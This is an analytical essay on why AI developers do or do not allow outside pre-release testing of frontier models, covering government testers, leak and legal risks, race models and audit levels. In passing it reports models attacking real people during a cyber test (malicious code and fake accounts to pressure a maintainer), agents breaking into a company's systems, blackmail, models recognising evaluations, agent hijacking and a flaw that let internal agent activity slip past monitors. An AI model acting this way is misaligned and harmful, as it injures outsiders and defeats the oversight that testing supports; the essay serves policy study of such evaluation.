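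A senior American official gave Politico two reasons, which Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats: the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The first reason is somewhat persuasive for a model that is good at finding security flaws, since defenders benefit from a head start. It is less clear why a few days of testing by a close ally would threaten that head start.

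Anthropic explained the decision by saying that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. That does not fully account for it, because UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, when Anthropic had also limited that model to approved American organisations. The company also said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's fuller account of the Politico story, says the developers had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and displeasing the White House.

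The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. He stressed that it still saw some of the most capable models early and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the US government, so the company may have satisfied both governments, though it is unclear which tested the model first.

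A rule that the US government tests models first causes problems even if a developer eventually gives both governments access. Two teams can test a model in the same week if they receive it together, but if they take turns, the developer has to delay the launch or shorten the second test, which may be only a few days long to begin with. The request also took the decision about access away from developers. Anthropic had for years been willing to let the institute test its models, but no commercial reward or better contract would have helped if its own government objected.

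The restriction seems to have been brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report, without immediate confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published in December 2026, supports the report by giving results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The Substack author thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In 96% of cases, the pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which weakens any reassuring result from those tests.

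### Why developers accept government testers

Five large developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and they often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Private evaluators have to negotiate for such versions one assessment at a time. Developers are also more willing to invite governments to test. Judging by the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, however, governments do not seem to get more time than private evaluators, and developers still fit the tests into a short period before launch.

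The reason developers most like to give for letting governments test their models is the governments' classified expertise, which Anthropic's Michael Sellitto cited in 2024, and it is a good reason. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as saying that the company's agreements would help "mitigate national security and large-scale public safety risks". Crampton also said that testing builds trust in AI systems, which benefits developers commercially as well as the public.

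Governments have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so a developer may trust them more with an unreleased model. This argument became weaker in July 2026, when UK AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and the institute has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring.

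The model's behavior contributed to the incident. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar failures in cybersecurity tests of their own models, so developers can hardly claim that models are always safer with them. But a government that wants models with reduced safeguards has to show that it can contain them, which takes more than a secure building. The Congressional Research Service also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats could itself attract attackers.

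Political goodwill probably matters more to the companies than they admit. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI announced its three new agreements one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review before release. The agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, so those reports can't have caused them, but a company that expected tougher rules had reason to show that voluntary testing worked. Meta came under direct pressure to sign.

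Such cooperation did little to protect Anthropic. It had let the government test its models since 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The export controls followed in June. A company in that position may expect little in return for cooperating with the next request but do so anyway to avoid making things worse, as Anthropic appears to have done over Mythos 5.1.

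Developers may also like how little the US government publishes. A private evaluator can release an embarrassing result, whereas CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August. When results stay unpublished, a developer can learn about a fault without telling customers or competitors. But the risk of publication doesn't stop every developer from allowing tests. Anthropic kept giving UK AISI early access while the institute published results about its models by name.

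Developers could have all of these motives at once, and they have not said how much weight they give each. The desire for government expertise best explains why they offer models with reduced safeguards, since testers with secret knowledge can learn the most from them. It explains less well why a company would sign a standing agreement, since it could invite government experts to a single test without one. Political pressure explains that better, at least for Meta.

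### Secrecy, scope and the role of the NSA

Critics' main objection to government testing is its secrecy, which is also what makes it attractive to developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework. Its researcher Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. A White House official had already said that even unclassified information would not necessarily become public.

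Secrecy makes it less risky for a developer to submit a model, since a bad result stays private, but it also makes it easier to refuse. If customers and journalists can't find out which companies took part, a company that stays away loses little public trust, and one that cooperates gets credit only by announcing it, as Altman did. The government could let outsiders compare developers by publishing a list of participants and the dates of their reviews, while keeping the test questions and other dangerous details secret.

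CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn wondered what government testing is for if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators, which their voluntary September accord with Trump encourages.

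The order is also narrow. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI partly fills this gap by also testing for biological and chemical risks, and UK AISI studies whether models sabotage research or evade control. But those tests fall outside the order and its 30-day provision. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the reviews are too short.

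Under the order, the NSA leads the Defense Department's part in building the benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside this process can catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, but they may lack the time or technical staff to check the NSA's work. Setting the threshold too high would miss dangerous models, while setting it too low would mean asking developers to submit harmless ones.

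Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term research for the government and include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. Many of these centers already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The assessors would check the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services.

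A second proposal addresses the order's lack of criteria for selecting trusted partners. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This would help a bank or power company find out whether it qualifies, and could let developers plan an early release without guessing which customers the government would accept.

The research centers would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint them. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. For a developer, though, the centers would be one more group with access to an unreleased model, and they would use up some of the 30 days unless they worked alongside the NSA.

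## Why developers hold back

Evaluators usually want more time and deeper access than developers give them, and developers have several reasons for holding back. Testing can delay a release, leak secrets and take up staff time. It can also produce a bad result that becomes public, or a written warning that is later used as evidence in court. Developers also sometimes doubt that evaluators are good enough to justify these drawbacks. The evidence is stronger for some of these worries than for others.

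### Delay

Developers rarely say what a day's delay costs them, but they clearly find delays expensive. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its latest model for six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called such delays "costly" and said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

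OpenAI lost time in June after it told the US government about GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch. The government asked it to limit the first release to a small group of vetted partners. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that OpenAI agreed but warned that this level of government access and oversight should not become permanent. Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked the government picking OpenAI's customers. A developer that shows a government its model early gives the government a chance to ask for a delay. A private evaluator has no such power, though a bad enough finding could also delay a release.

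The best argument that developers exaggerate how much outside testing delays a release is that running the tests caused neither delay. Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards, and OpenAI was waiting for the government. Outsiders can test a model while the developer's own staff prepare the launch, and if they find nothing serious, the release date doesn't have to change. If they find something serious, the developer loses time fixing it, but it would probably have to fix it eventually.

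This argument is stronger for short tests than for long ones. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) generally favour more access but accept that longer tests could interfere with release schedules. The dispute over whether the US government could have a model for 90, 30 or 14 days suggests that companies expect the same. A four-week test has to either start on a fairly unfinished model or finish after the developer is ready to launch.

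### Leaks

An evaluator with access to an unreleased model could leak it or help someone else steal it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn to get past its safeguards. Evaluators could also expose it by accident, have their login details stolen or keep their access after the work ends. Google, which has its own secrets to protect, helped fund the project, but the risks are plausible.

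The danger grows as evaluators get deeper access. Some ask for log-probabilities, the numbers that show how likely a model considered each possible next piece of text. Charnock and colleagues point out that a skilled analyst can use these to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works with several developers may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

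In April 2026 a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* reports that they relied on a person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company. They also used data from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company, to guess where the model was online. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the outside company's systems. The case shows that an evaluator's credentials can be a weak point. But nobody reported that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were stolen, and the person seems to have been a contractor's employee rather than an independent safety tester.

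Security incidents caused by outsiders seem uncommon in other industries. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 such incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about a dozen a year. However, the study could count only the incidents that came to light, and few of those companies had anything as tempting to steal as a frontier model.

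Developers already risk leaks from their own employees, who know more than any evaluator and can often leave for a competitor. GovAI argues that embedded evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees if the evaluators' contracts temporarily barred them from joining a competitor afterwards. Evaluators also have a lot to lose, since an organisation that leaked a model might never get access to another. After the Mercor breach, Meta paused its contracts with the company and several groups of users sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

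Fear of leaks is a weak reason to refuse black-box access to a model that customers will be using in two weeks, but a much better reason to be careful with the weights, or with a version that will help anyone build a weapon on request.

### Staff time

The developer's staff have to set up the evaluator's access, answer questions and check that nothing confidential gets out. Homewood and colleagues add that senior managers may have to negotiate the terms and lawyers may have to supervise the release of documents. Some of this work takes as long for a small review as for a large one, so it is a greater burden on smaller companies. The Frontier Model Forum also counts the computing power needed to rerun a developer's tests as a real cost.

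Even a developer's own reports take effort away from its products. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's system cards often run to hundreds of pages and take substantial effort that the company could have spent pursuing commercial advantage.

The financial cost is small for a large developer, though. If ten employees, each costing $1 million a year, spent a month only helping evaluators, the company would pay a little over $800,000. Real engagements may need far less. For the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. GovAI thinks the burden is relatively heavier for evaluators, who have few qualified staff and may have to take them off other tests.

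The more serious problem is that, as Charnock and colleagues note, a developer may have few employees who know how to set up secure access, and those employees may not have time. They may well be busy securing the model for launch. This is a reason to appoint someone to deal with evaluators and prepare their access early rather than to refuse them.

### Damaging findings

A developer that invites outsiders to look for faults risks unfair headlines about what they find. In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge, and models took unauthorised action in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. But AISI had switched off the filters that block such misuse in the public versions and had deliberately given the models internet access. Some runs also had misconfigured prompts, which made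 the task harder and pushed the model towards more extreme methods. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) explains these conditions in its text, but its headline names the companies without mentioning the conditions.

Evaluators can also make mistakes. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who wrongly concludes that a company has broken its own safety policy will bring it undeserved bad publicity. Developers that refuse outside assessment avoid this risk. GovAI fears that voluntary assessments could therefore punish well-meaning companies and discourage others from taking part. The worry about publicity helps explain why developers negotiate hard over what evaluators may publish, though they usually cite trade secrets.

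Developers seem able to survive bad findings, however. Anthropic has publicized some of its own, including that a model would engage in blackmail. Casper and co-authors found no public record of a specific fix for most of the significant risks in published evaluation reports. If companies felt great public pressure after each report, they would presumably announce more fixes. The damage probably depends on the finding. Few customers will leave over a jailbreak that other models share, but more might leave over a report that a model attacked a stranger.

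GovAI accepts that developers can't entirely avoid harm from unfavorable findings, because assessments are partly meant to find improprieties. A developer can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and publish a reply. If it could also remove unfavorable findings, readers would have little reason to trust the favorable ones.

### Written warnings and legal exposure

Homewood and colleagues note that a review can help to establish negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, if it shows that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond properly. Suppose an evaluator warns a developer in writing that its model can break into hospital networks. If the developer releases the model anyway and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, the hospital could use the warning as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer.

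A confidentiality contract may not keep an outside evaluator's warning out of court. GovAI cites the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could also order a developer to hand over an evaluator's notes, including passing remarks never intended for a court.

An outside report can create legal risk by documenting a model's flaws, but a developer that tests its own models already has many such documents. The report adds to them mostly when it finds something that employees missed, and a responsible developer should want those findings most. Refusing an outside test also carries legal risk, since a court might ask why a company turned down a test that its competitors accepted. Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to help a company show that it took reasonable care, though the law has not settled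 what reasonable care means for frontier AI.

A written warning from evaluators is riskiest for a developer that expects to release its model whatever they find. A developer that would fix the fault or postpone the launch has less to fear. This risk may therefore most deter the companies that most need outside testing.

### Doubts about evaluators

Developers can also reasonably question the quality of outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluators' methods vary in quality and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. It also finds that few people have both deep knowledge of a field such as biology and the skill to draw out everything a model can do. Even AISI, one of the best-resourced evaluators in the world, made mistakes in July.

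Limited staff can also lower the quality of the work. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had so much material to review that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which GovAI describes as often unreliable.

Developers that dismiss outside evaluations as shallow are partly to blame for the problem, because they decide how much time and access evaluators get. The investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved. OpenAI first planned for them to stay two days. They eventually had six, but they received a more complete set of records only on their last visit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that limits on information and time cast doubt on evaluators'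 methods and findings.

Evaluators have done better with more access. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's software mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, making monitors much less likely to check that activity. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. The finding suggests that some of evaluators' weak results come from limited access, though one success doesn't prove that evaluators are competent in general.

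### The developer's calculation

These considerations fit into a simple inequality. A developer that cares only about its own interests grants access when:

**flaws found + credibility + legal credit > delay + expected leaks + staff time + expected bad publicity**

Every term is an amount of money. "Flaws found" is what the developer saves by learning about faults before release. Credibility is the extra business and goodwill the test brings. Legal credit is the protection the test gives in court, minus any legal risk it creates. For leaks and bad publicity, the developer multiplies the possible loss by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts as $10 million. Doubts about the evaluator's competence don't need a separate term because a poor evaluator finds fewer flaws, adds less credibility and is more likely to cause a leak or a false alarm.

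The inequality leaves out the harm to others that testing prevents, except where that harm would have led the developer to lose customers, pay damages or face new regulation.

An invented example, in millions of dollars, shows how much this can matter.

| | Original test | Cheaper test |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 50 | 20 |
| Expected leaks | 10 | 2 |
| Staff time | 2 | 2 |
| Expected bad publicity | 20 | 20 |
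| **Total cost to the developer** | **82** | **44** |
| **Gains to the developer** | **50** | **50** |
| Harm avoided by others | 200 | 200 |
| **Decision** | **Refuses** | **Agrees** |

The original test would cost the developer 82 and bring total benefits of 250, but the developer would receive only 50 of those benefits, so it refuses. It agrees once the cost of delay falls to 20 and the expected cost of leaks falls to 2, although the public benefits no more than before. Both reductions are necessary, because cutting only the cost of delay would leave a total cost of 52, and cutting only the cost of leaks would leave 74, both above the developer's benefit of 50. Eliminating staff costs would not change either decision.

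How the developer shortens the delay also matters. At 2.5 a day, cutting the delay from 20 days to eight lowers its cost from 50 to 20. The developer could save those 12 days by giving evaluators the model earlier or by cutting the test short. With a shorter test, however, the evaluators would probably find fewer flaws, and both the developer's gains and the public's would fall. If the developer's gains fell by more than 6, it would refuse again.

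Another option is to raise the developer's gains from testing instead of lowering its costs. If the developer had to pay for just over 16% of the harm to others, it would accept even the original test, because 16% of 200 is 32, the amount by which the test's cost exceeds the developer's gain.

Real developers also decide how much testing to allow, and they can weigh each extra day or deeper form of access in the same way. The first few days of testing may catch the most obvious faults and earn the evaluator a mention in the system card. Another two weeks might reveal subtler problems, but the extra time adds less credibility and is more likely to delay the launch. This could be why developers often allow a few days of testing rather than none or the 20 business days that AEF-1 suggests.

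### A release race between two companies

A company that delays a release by two weeks for testing can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but if both delay, neither falls behind. The table gives invented payoffs for two such companies, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
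| **A skips testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose company A expects company B to test. A then expects a payoff of 3 from testing and 4 from skipping, so it skips. If A expects B to skip, it expects 1 from testing and 2 from skipping, so it still skips. B reasons the same way, so both companies skip and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither company is reckless or mistaken about the value of testing.

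Researchers have studied more elaborate races of this kind, usually about safety precautions in general. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies need many rounds of development to win, and those that take precautions spend more and move more slowly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company race in which a company always earns more within a round by cutting corners. The only penalty comes later, as a growing risk to that company. In both models, the careless company bears the risk it creates. Much of the risk from a real frontier model falls on other people, so the temptation to cut corners could be even greater than in these models.

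A rule that made both companies test would give them 3 each. They might welcome it, since each would lose more from its rival's freedom to skip testing than it gained from its own. A rule that bound only one company would leave that company with 1 and its rival with 4. A company therefore has good reason to oppose a law that does not cover its competitors, even if it would willingly test under one that did. The rule also has to specify a decent test, because otherwise both companies could comply with a brief check of an unfinished model.

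A reward could encourage companies to test without forcing them. If each company received 2 for testing, both would get 5 when they both tested. A company that tested alone would get 3, and its rival would still get 4 for skipping. Each company would then do better by testing, whether its rival tested (5 rather than 4) or skipped (3 rather than 2). Any reward above 1 would be enough. A reward of 2 would cost 4 in total, which a government might find worthwhile if the tests spared the public more than that in harm. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which studies rewards and penalties in a similar race, finds that companies' individual interests conflict with the group's only under some conditions. Under others, a reward may just pay companies for what they would have done anyway.

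### Why some developers test anyway

In the simple race, neither company allows outside testing, but real developers do, including the five that signed voluntary agreements with CAISI. Charnock and colleagues take such voluntary testing as a sign that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. That goes a little too far, because developers' choices show only that they find the tests they already allow worthwhile. Many of those tests are short and shallow, and a developer could sensibly accept them while refusing anything more.

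Unlike in the simple race, developers release models repeatedly. Suppose each company tests every model until its rival skips a test, and then never tests again. A company that skips gains 1 now, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 1 at every later release, when both get 2 instead of 3. Skipping stops being worthwhile once the company expects more than one further release, and frontier developers expect many more. But the threat of retaliation deters skipping only if each company can see what the other did, and confidential government reviews make that difficult. A developer that skipped a review, or allowed only a token one, might never face retaliation.

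Customers can punish a careless company too, if they find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing in that round. Suppose the market is worth 12, precautions cost 1, and a company that skips them moves twice as fast as its careful rival. It earns 8 if nobody finds out. If it had been careful, it would have earned 5, which is half the market minus the cost of precautions. Skipping precautions is therefore less profitable on average when the chance of exposure is above three in eight. That is a high chance for poor testing, which is easy to conceal, and some customers may not care how well a developer tested its model as long as it works.

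Some leaders also care about safety for its own sake. A chief executive who values a proper test at more than 1, apart from any profit, will run one regardless of what the rival does, just as they would if offered a reward. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that such motives matter, because no law required it and competitors were free to carry on. Amodei said it was meant to show that responsible practices are possible and to push the rest of the industry towards them. The delay is weaker evidence about outside testing, since Anthropic was waiting for its own staff to improve the safeguards. CyberScoop also reports that Amodei proposed a law under which a federal body could decide when companies must pause training, which suggests that even a company willing to lose time alone would prefer its competitors to lose time too.

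Finally, the race to launch is a weaker reason to hold back if evaluators start early, because they can do much of their work while the developer is still training the model or preparing to release it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to do this for models used inside the company. The developer would regularly save checkpoints during training and send an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. It would then wait a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90, before putting that checkpoint to general use inside the company, but it could keep training the model in the meantime.

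Using the same approach before a public release would reduce the disadvantage of testing alone. Suppose it raised the lone tester's payoff from 1 to 2.5 and lowered its rival's from 4 to 2.5, because the rival no longer reached the market much sooner. Both companies would then do better by testing, without any rule or reward. Testing would still cause some delay, because evaluators would have to repeat their most important tests on a nearly final version.

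## What developers gain from outside testing

Outside testing helps a developer most directly by revealing faults in time to fix them. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The testers found some ordinary software flaws and, after further analysis, worked out how to combine them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent through the material it reads. The combined attack got past several protections and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

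UK AISI's work with OpenAI that year lasted longer. Between May and August, the two tested and improved the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping someone build a biological weapon. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, which means much of this work came early enough to affect the launch.

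Private testers have also prompted developers to fix their products. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. It was more concerned that the design relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. An attacker who defeated the monitoring might have faced few other safeguards. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI reworked whole parts of the product in response to its outside testers.

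OpenAI had good reason to publicise these fixes, so they are weak evidence of how often testing leads to fixes. Most of the significant findings in the Belfer Center's collection have no specific fix that has been made public.

The value of an early warning also depends on how long the repair takes. If a flaw takes a day to fix, finding it a week before launch is only slightly better than finding it a week after, unless an attacker finds it first. Redesigning a product takes much longer, and a developer that discovers a weak design after launch must leave its customers exposed or withdraw the product. Testing before release is therefore most valuable when it uncovers deep problems, which testers are least likely to find in four days. Even CAISI needed a second look to see how dangerous the software flaws it had found were in combination.

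Safeguards have become stronger during the years outsiders have tested them. Computer Weekly reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, though the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Its reports to developers probably contributed to the improvement, as did the developers' own work, but nobody has separated the two effects.

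*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and they differ more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, xAI and Google only since May 2026. Outside testing may explain the difference, but a company that takes safeguards seriously will probably both spend more on them and invite more testers, so a comparison of four models can't show whether the testing helped.

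A flaw missed before release can cost a developer a lot of money. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the US government's action against Fable 5 in June to an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of hacking tasks. If that is right, Anthropic lost access to its market days after launch because of one weakness in a safeguard. An evaluator who had found it a month earlier would have saved the company a great deal of money, though a few more days of testing might not have been enough to find it.

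### Customers, governments, insurers and investors

Outside testing could also pay for itself by attracting business. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit saves each customer from having to evaluate a model alone, and that developers who pass one will gain an advantage over those who don't. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits or use them, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the argument. The argument is still sensible, provided that customers ask for independent testing and can recognise a good test.

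Some business customers seem to want assurance about AI products. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, recently joined with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a service that presumably responds to such demand. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check how a company protects its customers' data, with AIUC-1, a certification based on technical tests of AI agents that are repeated every quarter. Customer demand for certification gives companies that sell agents a reason to welcome testers. But these companies often build their agents on a model that someone else developed, and that developer has the same reason only if the sellers start to ask about the model too.

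Telling a strong evaluation from a weak one is harder. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report. A customer could easily read that report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants buyers to know who did the work, what the evaluator examined and what it left out. Schellman sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter expectations, but the example is realistic, since a developer can truthfully advertise outside testing whether the evaluators had four days or four months.

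Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that advertising an outside test brings a developer $5 million in extra sales. A thorough test costs $3 million, including delay and staff time, and a token test costs $200,000. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the developer keeps $2 million after the thorough test and $4.8 million after the token one. It will choose the thorough test only if finding the additional flaws is worth at least $2.8 million to it, or if better-informed customers spend enough more to make up the difference. Demand for "independent testing" in general could therefore produce many cheap tests.

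Governments can insist on specific tests more easily than most customers, because they can write them into contracts and have their own testers. An analysis by Fudan University describes a US national security memorandum that gives military and intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update how they buy AI. One of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", which could mean outside testing, the agencies' own tests or little more than a supplier's promises. The memorandum also calls for agencies to adopt models quickly and from several suppliers. Having several suppliers makes it easier for an agency to turn away a developer that refuses testing, but the pressure to move quickly makes the agency less likely to wait for a long test.

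Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require an audit by an accredited auditor, at a stated level of rigour, before buying AI for areas such as health and defence. This would give developers a stronger incentive than a general preference for tested models, but its effect would depend on how much a developer wanted government business. Passing an audit would also not help a company whose dispute with the government was about something else, as Anthropic's was with the Pentagon.

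Insurers care about the quality of a test because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Some have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others offer special cover for it. An audit could help an insurer price a policy for the developer, or for a business that builds on the developer's model. AIUC's proposed underwriting standard shows how an insurer could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. But insurers normally learn to judge risks from past claims, and there are few or none for the worst harms a frontier model might cause. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for everyday risks of using AI, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Insurance would do less to encourage the tests for biological weapons or loss of control that evaluators most want to run before release.

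Investors can lose money too, and an accident at one company may hurt its competitors, as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt the nuclear industry. Brundage and colleagues cite growing interest in AI risk among investors, but they mostly discuss what investors would gain from audits, not what investors have demanded. A large investor could ask to see an evaluator's full report in confidence and hire an expert to judge it, which few customers can do. But it may also want the next model released quickly. A developer with no product to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., faces no pressure from customers, so its investors may be the only ones with a commercial reason to ask for outside testing.

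Another weakness of commercial demand is that even better-informed buyers may give developers few reasons to allow outside testing before release, though they may give good reasons to accept it afterwards. A business choosing a model three months after launch is served just as well by a test from the second month as by one from before release. An insurer writing a one-year policy will care more about repeated tests, like AIUC's quarterly ones. The exceptions are customers who want the model on its first day and cannot easily switch to another model later.

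### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell customers and others how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, takes longer and relies less on what the company says. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time | Main access | Confidence it supports | Cost |
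|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Typically a few weeks, up to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with their reasoning and log-probabilities; some internal documents | No glaring problem in one system, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Partial access to internal workings; versions without safeguards; samples of logs; interviews with staff | The company followed its stated practices in the areas examined | About $1 million or more |
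| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision or system | No major hidden problem, short of very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | No significant deception, even by a company determined to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

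At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and can turn some safeguards on and off. After three weeks of testing, it might conclude that it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, and it would not know if the company had an undisclosed, more dangerous model.

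An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. It also checks that the model it tested is the one the company deploys, which addresses the weakness of testing an early checkpoint. It interviews staff and reads records of decisions, which can show whether the company follows its written policies. It still assumes that the company is not deceiving it and that the parts it did not examine resemble the parts it did.

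At AAL-3, the auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them and can track its computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 adds several independently chosen teams and is meant for parties that don't trust the company at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Neither level was feasible when they wrote. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates.

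They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Current practice lags behind these recommendations. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of the usual few weeks. METR had unusually deep access during its three weeks inside Anthropic, but an AAL-2 audit takes months.

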